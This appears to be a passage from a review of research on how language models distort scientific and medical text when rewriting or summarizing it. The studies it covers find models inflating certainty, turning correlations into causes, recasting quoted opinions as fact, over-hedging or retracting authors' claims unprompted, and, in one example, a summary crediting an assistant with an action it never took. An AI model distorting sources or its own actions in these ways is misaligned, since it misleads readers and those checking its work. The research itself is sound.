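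| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, as news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified | Rises per fall, science | Rises per fall, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
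| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most models raised expressed certainty more often than they lowered it. The exceptions were GPT-5.4 nano and LLaMA 3.3 on science, where increases and decreases were roughly balanced, and LLaMA 3.3 on X-ray reports, where decreases clearly outnumbered increases.

Even an unbiased model would show some asymmetry, because a heavily hedged sentence has more room to gain certainty than to lose it. To allow for this, Belem and colleagues ranked the source sentences by certainty and compared the bottom quarter with the top quarter. On science, every model except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened 50–75% of the least certain sentences, while the models weakened 20–50% of the most certain ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also strengthened about a fifth of the most certain sentences. Where one paper reported that participants "perceived"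 alcohol advertisements to breach an industry code, Claude wrote that they had "identified" the advertisements as violating it, which implies that the violations were real.

The reported rates depend heavily on counting slight changes. When the team counted only the pairs that the judge called clearly different, the rate for news rewriting fell from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6%. Four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. The best of the older scoring models also gave lower rates, 29–42% for the same five models' news versions, though it too found more change in science than in X-ray reports. Models seem to shift certainty slightly often and a lot only sometimes, and the "up to 75%" figure consists mostly of slight shifts.

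Differences in the prompts may explain part of the gap between science and medicine. The prompt for scientific paraphrases told the models to avoid copying phrases from the source, so a model that followed it had to reword the author's hedges. The X-ray paraphrase prompt had no such instruction, and the simplification prompt told the models to preserve all clinical information. Belem and colleagues suggest instead that, because a scientific finding is a general claim about the world, a model's training data may have included similar claims, and the model may fall back on their familiar, firmer phrasing, whereas it has no prior knowledge of one patient's lungs. Nobody has tested this explanation with the prompts held constant.

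Human journalists appear to do better. The same judge found a change in only 23.9% of their news sentences about these findings. But the comparison wasn't controlled. The journalists had other goals and may have had other information, such as the full paper, while the models had one sentence and an instruction to write like a reporter for the *New York Times*. The 23.9% also includes both increases and decreases in certainty, which makes it hard to reconcile with the results of Wührl and colleagues, whose raters found increases alone in about 33% of the public versions they examined. Since the two methods give such different results for human writing, they can't establish a precise gap between people and models.

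### Paraphrasing a paraphrase

Text often passes through several rewrites, for example when someone asks a chatbot to shorten a summary that another chatbot wrote. To imitate this, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output until it had produced five versions, and compared every version with the original.

On scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first rewrite and the rates then levelled off, but on X-ray sentences, the share with inflated certainty kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The share that became less certain stayed flat for all the models. In one chain, tiny collections of fluid around the lungs went from "could be" present to "may be present" and then to "are present". In another, an opacity that "could represent" early pneumonia became infiltrates "suggested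 by" it, and finally infiltration "evidenced by" it. A reader who compared only neighboring versions might accept each step as a fair paraphrase.

The team counted 4.84 uncertainty markers per 100 words in the X-ray sentences, against 1.54 in the scientific findings. Inflation may have kept building up because there were more hedges to drop, but the X-ray sentences were chosen partly for their uncertain wording, and the two sets of texts differ in many other ways. The experiment also had no human comparison, so it is unclear whether the wording would drift as far if people passed on the same sentences.

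### Larger models

The five models were mostly small or cheap. For the two tasks with the highest rates, Belem and colleagues also tested larger models from three of the companies.

| Model | Science as news: rises | Science as news: falls | X-ray paraphrase: rises | X-ray paraphrase: falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
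| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

In some model families, larger models distorted less when rewriting news. Total distortion fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for Opus 4.7, and from 75.3% for the smaller Gemini model to 69.5% for the larger one. For OpenAI's models, it rose slightly, from 44.3% for GPT-5.4 nano to 46.1% for GPT-5.4.

The totals don't show the direction of the changes, which depends on both the model and the task. When GPT-5.4 rewrote findings as news, it made them less certain about twice as often as it made them more certain, the reverse of Gemini's pattern. But when GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of X-ray sentences, it almost always made them more certain. The general claim that language models exaggerate certainty is therefore too simple, even if limited to spring 2026.

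### From sentences to abstracts

Because few people ask a chatbot to paraphrase a single sentence, Belem and colleagues ran a second test on 500 abstracts from five fields in the life, earth and social sciences. The abstracts were published in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. The models either rephrased the whole abstract at about the same length or summarized it in one sentence, as if for a literature review. The judge then listed the claims that appeared in both the original abstract and the model's version, and compared how much certainty the two texts expressed about each claim.

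The models changed the expressed certainty of between 15.0% (GPT-5.4 nano) and 24.8% (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) of the matched claims. These rates are lower than those for single sentences, but the changes were far more skewed toward greater certainty. The ratio of increases to decreases ranged from 3.1 to 1 for GPT-5.4 nano to 11.3 to 1 for Claude Haiku 4.5. LLaMA 3.3, which had raised and lowered certainty about equally often on single findings, raised it 3.6 times as often as it lowered it on the matched claims.

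Several differences between the tests could lower the rate in the abstract test. It did not include the news task, which had the highest rates. Its prompts asked the models to keep an academic tone and did not tell them to avoid the source's phrases. The judge had the harder job of finding the matching claims before comparing them, and may have missed slight changes. It also did not score claims that the summary left out, so dropping a whole sentence of caveats would not count against a summary on this measure.

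Even when only a small share of claims change, most rewritten abstracts can contain at least one changed claim. If each abstract makes five claims and each claim has a 15% chance of changing, independently of the others, 56% of the rewritten abstracts will contain at least one changed claim. If the chance is 25%, the share is 76%.

The abstract test is closer to ordinary summarizing, so its rates better indicate what readers of summaries will encounter. But those rates are less certain, because nobody compared the judge's claim-by-claim ratings of abstracts with human ratings. Belem and colleagues call the results initial evidence. The published rates also combine full-length rephrasing with one-sentence summaries, whose rates probably differ.

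A parallel test on 800 complete X-ray findings sections gave rates of only 2–5%. The team had chosen half of the single sentences for their uncertainty, but a whole section needed only one uncertain sentence to qualify. Most of the other sentences in a section are plain description, which leaves little to distort.

### Shortening and prior belief

Random word choice is an unlikely cause of the inflated certainty, because setting the temperature to 0 made it worse. Shortening is a more plausible cause, since a model can save words by deleting a hedge such as "the evidence suggests that" and keeping the claim.

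Belem and colleagues tested in two ways whether shortening explains the added certainty. In a regression, shorter rewrites were more likely to gain certainty, but rewriting as news still raised that chance after the team adjusted for length, closeness of meaning and the model used. The team also looked only at rewrites within one word of the original's length. In the news task, about 45–55% of these still gained certainty for several models. Shortening therefore explains only part of the added certainty. Much of the rest comes from word substitutions, such as replacing "show" with "prove", which don't change the length.

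A model might also strengthen the claims it believes and weaken those it doubts. To test this, the team asked each model whether it supported or opposed each scientific claim and how certain it was, then combined the answers into a single score and compared the scores with the changes in expressed certainty. The correlation was about −0.1, which is too weak to be meaningful and is negative, whereas the explanation implies a positive correlation. This counts against the explanation, provided that a model's stated opinions are a fair guide to what influences its rewriting.

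### Writing conventions and the meaning of hedges

Models may make findings sound more certain because they were trained on a great deal of science journalism, which favors firm language. One paper reported studies that "provide evidence" that growth factors could make amputation wounds regenerate. Asked for a news version, GPT-5.4 nano kept "provide evidence", while Claude, Gemini and Qwen all wrote that scientists or researchers "have discovered" it. The tests support part of this explanation. Given the same finding, the same model changed the expressed certainty more often when asked for news than when asked for a paraphrase. The gap ranged from about 5 percentage points for LLaMA 3.3 to 27 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

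It is still conjecture that models learned to change expressed certainty from journalism. If they only copied the average human reporter, their rates of change in news writing should be near 23.9%. Genre also cannot explain why certainty changes in plain paraphrases.

Models may also misjudge how strong each hedge is. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, sets of simulated predictions and had them describe each set by choosing from a fixed list of phrases, such as "very likely" and "unlikely". The models mostly made the same choices when given the same set again, but the phrases often did not match the numbers, especially when the models had to describe how uncertain a prediction was. Supplying the key statistics directly did not solve the problem, so the errors seem to arise when the models translate numbers into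 words.

A model that ranks hedges badly could easily swap one for another of different strength, which could help explain why certainty changes so often in both directions. But this was a test of describing numbers, and it doesn't explain why the errors in rewriting should lean towards more certainty.

### Training on human preferences

Developers first train a language model to continue text, which produces a base model. In later stages they teach it to follow instructions, often by having people compare pairs of answers and training the model towards the kind they prefer. If people prefer confident answers, the model will learn to give them.

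The usual evidence on how training changes expressed certainty comes from 2023 models. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared three versions of GPT-3 on multiple-choice questions: a base model, one trained on example answers, and one trained further on human preferences. The first two expressed doubt more often than confidence, while the third expressed confidence more often. Meta's Llama 2 models showed the same reversal between their base and chat versions.

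Zhou and colleagues then examined a reward model, the component that scores answers during this kind of training. For questions about capital cities, it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones ("I'm certain it's") 0.82, and doubtful ones ("I think it's") −1.86. The human choices it was trained on showed a similar but much weaker pattern. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the texts that people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of confidence were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so people seem to have preferred answers with no marker of either kind. This fits how models drop hedges when they rewrite text, usually changing "may cause" to "causes" rather than "definitely causes".

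One of the four preference datasets behind the reward model consisted of human ratings of summaries, so a bias against hedges could have affected summaries directly. But the experiments tested question answering, where a hedge expresses the model's own doubt rather than an author's. A model could learn to sound sure of its own answers and still copy an author's "may" when summarizing. This explanation is plausible for summaries, but nobody appears to have run the obvious test of comparing base and preference-trained versions of one model on a rewriting task.

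### Newer GPT models that add doubt

Evidence from autumn 2026 makes the preference explanation harder to apply to every model, because some recent models hedge too much. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models revise 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers, all written before ChatGPT's release. The prompt asked for a version that "holds up under peer review". A model judge compared each revision with the original, tracked what happened to each original claim, and counted ungrounded qualifications, meaning doubts or limits that the original did not support.

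The authors' own paragraphs had 0.04 of these per 100 words, compared with 0.02 in GPT-4o's revisions, 0.29 in GPT-5.5's and 0.94 in GPT-6-Astra's. Astra softened 38% of the authors' claims and retracted another 7.9%, either by denying them or by writing that the evidence did not establish them. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted 0.4%. The GPT versions from 5.1 onwards ran with high reasoning effort, so the trend may partly reflect that setting.

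The number of qualifications the models added depended heavily on the request. When Liao and colleagues asked only for a polish, none of the 12 models added more qualifications than the originals contained. Astra added about 80% as many qualifications when they asked it to make a paragraph scientifically accurate, with no mention of reviewers, as when they asked for a paragraph that would survive review. Naming a likely reviewer's concerns had the strongest effect.

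Repeated rewriting could also reduce expressed certainty. Several models reviewed their own paragraphs and then revised them to answer the review. After one round, the three most recent GPT versions had retracted 11–25% of the authors' claims, compared with 1.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. One paper claimed that its network was more stable, but a revision said "we therefore do not claim" this. When the models only polished the paragraphs, the number of qualifications was unchanged after three rounds. In the X-ray chains, where the request was simply to paraphrase, the text had become steadily more certain.

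Some of the added caution was justified. Two doctoral students checked Astra's revisions against the full papers, focusing on claims that the judge had marked as retracted. They agreed that Astra had changed 48 claims, and both called the change warranted in 28 cases and unnecessary in 10. A smaller share of the added qualifications was warranted. Of 60 from Astra and two other models, both students judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. In one unnecessary change, a paper had concluded that the journal *eLife* simplifies its lay summaries more, and the paper's readability scores supported this. Astra wrote instead that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification".

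In a summary, even the warranted changes would be unfaithful, because they would correct the paper without the reader knowing. Liao and colleagues studied revision, not summarizing, so their rates don't apply to summaries. Their main measures also detect added doubt, so a polished paragraph that had lost a hedge would score well. But a user who asks a recent GPT model for a "careful" or "accurate" summary could plausibly get one that is less certain than the paper.

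Liao and colleagues cannot tell which part of training causes the behavior, but another of their results suggests a possible cause. Two AI reviewers scored Astra's paragraphs an average of 1.22 points higher out of 10 when it had addressed likely reviewers' concerns than when it had only polished the text. Across four models, removing only the qualifications lowered the overall score by 0.82 points, though this also made the paragraphs shorter. The AI reviewers rewarded expressions of doubt, whereas the human choices that Zhou and colleagues examined tended to go against them. If developers now train on such AI ratings, newer models could learn to hedge more, but neither study shows that this is happening.

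### Fewer hedges in machine-learning abstracts

If language models strip hedges from the text they rewrite, scientific writing as a whole might now contain fewer of them. For *SciZoom*, Jang, Lee and Choi (2026) collected 44,946 papers from four leading conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2020 and 2025, and split them at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They counted ten common hedges, including "may", "suggest" and "likely", in the abstracts. The rate fell from 1.88 per 1,000 words before the release to 1.45 after it, a drop of 22.8%. The rate of assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" hardly changed, from 9.29 to 9.25.

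The drop in hedging is statistically significant. Hedging also fell at each of the two conferences with papers from both periods, by 31.1% at NeurIPS and 20.7% at ICLR. But the drop is small in absolute terms, from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four, based on an average abstract of 177 words.

Jang and colleagues argue that the selective loss of hedges points to language models, because a change in research norms would also have made assertive words more common. This is weak support, since authors can drop a "may" without adding a "prove". The count also doesn't separate papers whose authors used a model from the rest, and it treats everything after November 2022 as one period although people adopted the tools gradually. The team didn't adjust for paper length, which grew by nearly half, or for topic. If a field moved from tentative theory towards benchmark results,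 its papers would contain fewer hedges even without ChatGPT.

A rough calculation also suggests that models can't account for the whole drop in hedging. Jang and colleagues cite an estimate that language models had substantially modified about 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If that share held for these papers and the other abstracts kept their old rate of hedging, the models would have had to delete practically every hedge in the abstracts they modified to produce a fall of 22.8%. Even the most inflationary models in the rewriting experiments did not do that. The share could be higher at machine-learning conferences, and it probably rose in 2025, but it must have been lower in 2023. Comparing authors' drafts before and after a model edited them would show the models' effect much better than comparing papers by publication date.

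## How experts rate the summaries and how readers understand them

The harm done by a changed verb or a missing hedge depends on how readers interpret it, which researchers cannot measure by comparing a summary with its source. Some have therefore asked professionals to grade model summaries, and others have tested what people understand or remember after reading one.

### A year of news briefs at *Science*

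The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which publishes *Science* and its sister journals, sends reporters a weekly package of 250- to 350-word news briefs on new papers. In December 2023, the team that writes the briefs began testing whether ChatGPT Plus, a paid version of the chatbot, could write them. Abigail Eisenstadt, the writer who led the trial, described it in Grammar Girl's *What a 'Science' magazine experiment says about the future of AI*, and the AAAS published its report in September 2025.

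Over about a year, ChatGPT summarized around 64 papers that the team had already covered, using three prompts for each. One asked for a summary in lay language, another for a precise summary that a high-school student could follow, and the third for a summary that followed the team's template, which starts with the main finding and then gives the background, methods and conclusion. The writer who had covered each paper scored its ChatGPT summaries from 1 to 5 on whether they were compelling and whether they would blend into the press package.

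The average scores all fell between 2 and 3. Eisenstadt wouldn't have dismissed most of the summaries outright, but thought they weren't worth the editing they needed. The team concluded that ChatGPT Plus did not meet its standards, according to *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?*, an entry in the Council for the Advancement of Science Writing's catalogue.

Eisenstadt's explanation is that ChatGPT could "transcribe" a paper but not "translate" it. Transcribing means restating the content in other words. Translating also means explaining the content's significance by relating it to earlier research and choosing what matters to the audience. When the team asked for one brief on two studies, which required finding a common theme, ChatGPT focused on only one. It did well on review articles, probably because those articles already include this kind of explanation.

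The lack of context also led to hype. ChatGPT repeatedly described studies as "groundbreaking", a word the team avoids because every study builds on others. The writers eventually changed the prompt to forbid the word.

A more serious fault, which came up a few times, was presenting a correlation as a cause. One paper had found a correlation between higher body-mass index in childhood and schizophrenia risk, and ChatGPT suggested the headline "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds." Eisenstadt said in Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases* that an editor would have to read the whole study, including the methods, to catch this. Sumner and colleagues found that university press officers often make the same mistake.

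The low scores can't be converted into a rate of unfaithful summaries, because a summary could keep every claim and condition in a paper and still score 2 for lacking context. Adding that context might make it less faithful, since much of what Eisenstadt calls translation isn't in the paper. The writers recorded their complaints as comments and did not count errors by type.

The writers also knew which text was ChatGPT's and were comparing it with their own work, at a time when people were debating whether chatbots would replace them. Eisenstadt acknowledged the risk of bias but had a good reason to use the writers as judges, since someone who hasn't read a paper won't notice when a summary leaves out the sample size or the fact that the subjects were mice. An outside judge could have read each paper and compared unlabeled versions, but that would have been much more work.

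The papers were probably harder than average, because the writers nominated some for their jargon, human subjects or the controversy around them. The prompts contained no examples, and the trial ended before the team could use reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The trial's scores are therefore a poor guide to how well models in use in December 2026 perform.

### The same sentence, read by different people

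An expert can approve a sentence that misleads another reader, because the two may interpret it differently. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested this with 18 one-sentence conclusions from recent articles in psychology and medicine. They wrote three versions of each conclusion, one as a generic (such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), one in the past tense, and one with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests that").

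Every participant saw all 18 conclusions, six in each wording. They rated each one on five-point scales for how widely it applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people", and how credible it was. They also rated its impact, meaning how likely they were to read more about the finding, share it or use it.

The participants were 192 laypeople, defined as people with at most a bachelor's degree, and 240 experts with higher degrees, including 136 psychologists and 65 biomedical researchers. Peters and colleagues also collected 50 sets of answers from ChatGPT-5 and 50 from DeepSeek-V3.1. The table shows how many points higher or lower each group rated the generics than laypeople did.

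| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not significant) |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

The biomedical researchers' and DeepSeek's ratings of how widely the same generics applied differed by about one point. Suppose a model's summary of a psychology paper says that musicians "hold stronger growth mindsets", a phrase from one of the 18 conclusions. A psychologist checking the summary may think of the musicians in the study and accept the sentence, while a lay reader is more likely to take it as a fact about musicians in general.

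When a claim changed from a generic to the past tense, psychologists' rating of how widely it applied fell by 0.49 points more than laypeople's did. Experts evidently notice how broad a generic is. Scientists might write generics because they assume that everyone understands the unstated limits, but if they also read generics that way, the change in wording should have had little effect on their ratings. Peters and colleagues suggest that scientists still use generics for brevity, or because they generalize without noticing or forget that outsiders will read the sentence differently.

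The past tense therefore does less to keep lay readers from overgeneralizing than Peters and Chin-Yee's coding might suggest. The gap between laypeople and psychologists was 0.32 points for generics but 0.81 for past-tense claims, so a lay reader may apply even a past-tense finding far more widely than a psychologist would. Peters and colleagues did not test whether an explicit limit, such as "in a 26-week trial", would narrow the gap.

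Cautious wording had little effect on credibility. Across all groups, participants rated past-tense claims slightly more credible than generics (by 0.05 points) and hedged claims slightly less credible (by 0.14). The type of hedge probably matters. At the end of the survey, participants chose the best way to report that a treatment had a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Of those with a preference, 64% chose "this study suggests", 16% the past tense and 6% the generic. Many disliked "might", and one wrote that it "doesn't need any study at all to say that".

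ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 26 of its 50 answers. In one of them, the stated reason was that hedging "can dilute the message". DeepSeek chose it only twice, so not all models favor generics.

Peters and colleagues suggest that models may put so many generics in their summaries because they overrate how credible generics are. This is possible, but the team did not compare the ratings with summaries by the same models. Fifty runs of one model also show only how consistently it answers, so they are not equivalent to separate readings by fifty people. Some of the high ratings may be reasonable, since DeepSeek often justified its answers by citing related research, and the evidence that statins work comes from far more than one study.

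The human ratings are ambiguous too. A participant who answered "all people" may have believed that the finding holds for everyone, or may only have been describing what the sentence means. The survey also did not ask whether participants already knew of a finding, so prior knowledge could have influenced their answers.

Peters and colleagues attribute the experts' caution to knowledge of their own field, because experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople. This evidence is weak because only 39 experts came from other fields. The 20 scientists among them rated generics as applying less widely than laypeople did, by 0.23 points, and this difference could be real but the sample was too small to confirm it.

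### Judging a summary without the paper

Many readers see only the summary, and even specialists who do so may not notice differences in quality. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), 69 people with a background in machine learning judged abstracts of papers from 2019 to 2022. Each paper had three abstracts: the authors' original, one that Llama 3.1 8B wrote from the full text, and the original as edited by the same model. Participants first rated one version for qualities such as clarity and trustworthiness, then saw all three and picked a favorite. About half knew how each abstract was produced, and the rest had to guess.

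Participants guessed correctly in 35 of 98 cases, about the rate expected by chance. They mistook 20 of the 33 fully generated abstracts for human work. One participant praised a generated abstract as the writing of "a well educated researcher".

In the study by Akpinar and colleagues, the group that knew who had written each version chose the edited abstract 55% of the time, while the group that had to guess had no significant favorite. The paper reports that readers preferred the edited abstracts, but that preference may be due as much to the label as to the text. In both groups, participants chose the version they had examined first only 22% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance, perhaps because they had found more faults in it.

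For abstracts that the model wrote alone, the average trust rating was practically the same without labels (0.51) and with them (0.54), on a scale from −2 to 2, although only the second average is significantly above zero. The team nevertheless suggests that disclosing a model's role raises trust even in these abstracts. Trust differed more between the groups for the authors' own abstracts (0.38 without labels and 0.78 with them) and the edited ones (0.28 and 0.83).

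Nobody in this experiment checked whether the abstracts were accurate. Participants had only the title and the abstracts, so they could not tell whether a claim went beyond the paper. One question was whether the abstract presented "logical and plausible information". An overgeneralized claim usually is logical and plausible, so an abstract could contain any of the errors described so far and still get a high rating for trust.

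Readers may prefer the less exact version. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from several sciences preferred the model-simplified texts for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments. According to the same study, replacing technical terms with everyday phrases makes a text easier to read but less precise. One example is "NP-hard", which puts a computing problem in a precisely defined class of difficulty. Such replacements would raise a text's clarity rating even where the lost precision matters.

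People are also poor judges of how much a summary influences them. Participants in *First Impressions* (2026) saw AI summaries next to user reviews, and most said they gave the reviews more weight. The summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants said they were. Participants were already skeptical of the AI, so a general warning not to trust it might not have helped.

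### Checking a summary from memory

A wrong summary can alter what people remember of a source, even when they have read it themselves. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026), people watched an animated video of a car hitting a pedestrian and later read a summary of it that was either accurate or contained a wrong detail. They all then took a recognition test about the original video.

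Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that the 331 participants saw a red car approach an intersection with either a stop sign or a yield sign, then read the summary 24 to 48 hours later. Those who read an accurate summary recalled the key details correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those who read a misleading one. It made no difference whether they believed an AI or a person had written the summary. Those who trusted AI less, or knew more about it, were no less likely to be misled.

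Suppose a researcher reads a paper and checks a summary of it two days later without reopening the paper. If the trial lasted 26 weeks but the summary gives 52, the wrong number may replace the right one in the researcher's memory, and the summary will then seem accurate.

The effect may be much larger or smaller for papers. The participants had watched a video and were not looking for errors in the summary, whereas a researcher who has studied a paper closely may reject a detail that doesn't fit the rest of the argument. Close study helps less with the small changes that models often make, such as replacing "reduced" with "reduces", because both versions fit the argument.

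Sim and colleagues also had ChatGPT and Gemini summarize videos of traffic incidents, and 95% of the summaries left out the collision. But the memory test used wrong details, so it doesn't show what happens when a summary omits a condition. Readers might still remember the condition, or forget it sooner because the summary didn't repeat it.

Experiments with written sources also found effects on memory. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated report. According to the team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, errors in such a report could distort both their memory of the incident and their view of it. Two safeguards, including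 actively reviewing the report, gave only partial protection.

In another experiment, run by MIT Media Lab researchers, misleading AI summaries and chats left people remembering less of the true information they had read and less sure of what they did remember, the Deccan Herald reported. The lab found more false memories after misleading chats than after misleading text. The researchers deliberately planted the false information, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary chatbot errors have this effect.

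None of these experiments used research papers, so they can't show how often a scientist's memory of a paper would fail in this way. They are still a good reason to check a summary with the paper open. The AAAS writers had some protection, because each could compare ChatGPT's version with the brief they had already written.

### Combining reader tests with text comparison

Reader studies can detect problems that comparing a summary with its paper would miss. The AAAS writers objected to summaries that didn't convey how a study fitted into its field, even though that information might not have been in the paper. The survey by Peters and colleagues showed that psychologists and laypeople can interpret the same past-tense sentence differently.

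Comparing a summary with its paper can reveal losses that readers of the summary can't notice, such as a missing placebo group or trial period. Researchers can also apply one rule to thousands of summaries, and the results don't depend on labels or on which version someone saw first. But the comparison can't show which losses change what readers believe.

A better experiment would combine the two by giving some people the dulaglutide abstract and others the model's summary, then asking both groups whether the trial showed that the drug works for longer than 26 weeks, or that it reduces weight. Any difference between the groups' answers would show how far the summary had misled its readers. None of the studies described here did this with human readers. The closest was Yun and colleagues' test of plain-language abstracts, which used language models as readers.

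## Studies of quoted views, debates and long arguments

Essays, court judgments and debates, unlike the dulaglutide abstract, contain many claims that the writer only reports and often rejects a few lines later. A summary that omits or changes who holds such a view contains an error called attribution loss, even if it copies the claim word for word.

### Stating a claim without endorsing it

A writer endorses a claim by presenting it as true. Writers can also mention a claim without endorsing it, most often through quotation, concession, supposition or irony.

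Quotation, direct or indirect, assigns a claim to someone else. "Lee argues that the dam is unsafe" commits the writer only to the fact that Lee argues this, while "Lee showed that the dam is unsafe" also commits the writer to the claim that the dam is unsafe. A summary that changes "argues" to "shows" therefore adds an endorsement that was not in the original text.

In a concession, the writer raises a point against their own position. A writer who says "One might object that the dam is unsafe" raises the claim without accepting it, usually to answer it. In "Admittedly, the dam is old, but it passed its last inspection," the writer accepts that the dam is old and denies only that its age proves it unsafe.

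In a supposition, a writer puts a claim forward for the sake of argument: "Suppose the dam breaks tonight. The water would reach the town in two hours." The second sentence depends on the first, and the writer hasn't predicted that the dam will break. Philosophers and mathematicians often suppose a claim they think is false to show that it leads to a contradiction.

An ironic writer says one thing and means another, often the opposite, as in "Nothing reassures a town like a cracked dam." No word in that sentence marks the irony, so readers have to recognize it from context.

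Quotations, concessions and suppositions usually have a marker, but it can be far from the claim. One "suppose" can apply to three pages, and an objection that opens with "critics say" can continue for several sentences without repeating those words. A model that uses a sentence from the middle of such a passage has to take the marker from elsewhere in the text. This may be why attribution is easy to lose, although none of the studies covered here tested the idea.

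### A constructed example

The following paragraph is constructed and does not come from a real paper:

> A four-day week would probably suit most of the offices we surveyed. One might object that output will fall, because staff will work eight hours less. That would follow if every hour were equally productive, but staff in these offices finished little on Fridays. Output may still fall in jobs such as reception, where someone has to be present.

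A one-sentence summary could misreport the objection in at least three ways.

| Summary sentence | Error |
|---|---|
| "The authors warn that a four-day week will reduce output." | The objection becomes the authors' own view, although they answered it. |
| "Output falls in a four-day week because staff work eight hours less." | The objection becomes a plain fact that nobody in particular holds. |
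| "The authors show that output does not fall in a four-day week." | The answer to one argument becomes a general result, and the exception for reception disappears. |

The second sentence would be easy to miss, because someone who checks only whether the claim appears in the source will find it there in almost the same words.

A summary misleads readers if it keeps the objection but leaves out the answer. A short summary can leave out both without misleading anyone, as in "The authors expect a four-day week to suit most of the surveyed offices, though output may fall in jobs such as reception."

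### Opinions that became facts

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, found attribution loss while testing whether chatbots could help journalists search documents. They collected 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. In July and August 2025, they asked ChatGPT (running GPT-5), Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents and cites them, five questions about the collection. The questions ranged from broad (the dominant arguments for a ban) to narrow (specific testimony, with page numbers). They gave each tool 10, 100 or all 300 documents, except ChatGPT, which accepted no more than 100.

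Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one error, meaning a claim that the documents did not support. NotebookLM made errors in 2 of its 15 answers, and ChatGPT and Gemini each made errors in 40% of theirs. The paper's methods section lists 10 answers for ChatGPT and 15 for Gemini, but its results section lists 15 for ChatGPT and 10 for Gemini. The methods section is probably right, because its counts imply 36 errors in total, and the five rated most severe would be 14% of those, as the paper reports.

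Few of the errors involved invented names or numbers. Often a tool described a document in a way the text didn't support, for example by calling an article "written for a general audience". In the other main pattern, which Hagar and colleagues call attribution drift, tools repeated opinions without saying whose they were. They presented a senator's opinion about TikTok's dangers, given at a hearing, as undisputed, and stated the worries of someone quoted in a news article as their own assertions. Some answers used phrases such as "is seen as", which hinted that a claim was an opinion but did not identify who held it.

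All three tools showed this pattern, but the study can't establish how common it is. Hagar and colleagues do not give a separate count for attribution drift. One of them marked all the answers alone, so it is unknown whether a second person would have found the same errors. The sample is also too small to rank the tools reliably, and chance could explain NotebookLM's lead.

The questions may also have affected what counts as a loss. When a user asks for the arguments in favor of a ban, the answer will list one side's claims, so a reader may understand "TikTok endangers national security" as something supporters of the ban say, even if no one is named. The same sentence would be much more misleading in an ordinary summary.

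### Who said what in a conversation

*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) counted how often summaries presented a speaker's statement as fact. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B, at temperature 0, summarize 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant. The prompt asked for a faithful summary and included two worked examples. Two trained annotators checked every summary for ten kinds of error, and the researchers settled any disagreements.

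| Error | What the summary does |
|---|---|
| Wrong turn sequence | Reports the exchanges in the wrong order |
| Missed turn | Leaves out a speaker's whole turn |
| Speaker misattribution | Gives a statement to the wrong speaker |
| Speaker identity bias | Assumes a speaker's gender, race or similar |
| Viewpoint distortion | Presents what a speaker said as true |
| Wrong linking | Connects details that do not belong together |
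| Changed meaning | Alters a word or phrase so that the meaning changes |
| Extrinsic conversation | Reports something that nobody said |
| Extrinsic context | Adds an outside explanation or correction |
| Missed conversation | Leaves out any detail at all |

Viewpoint distortion is the form of attribution loss in which a summary presents an opinion or report as fact. In one of the paper's examples, a user turns down some television series, citing too many episodes and too little time. The summary states as fact that the user "did not have enough time" for them. In another, an assistant writes that it is looking up a recipe online, and the summary states that it began looking one up. The second example is more serious because an assistant can claim to have done something it never did.

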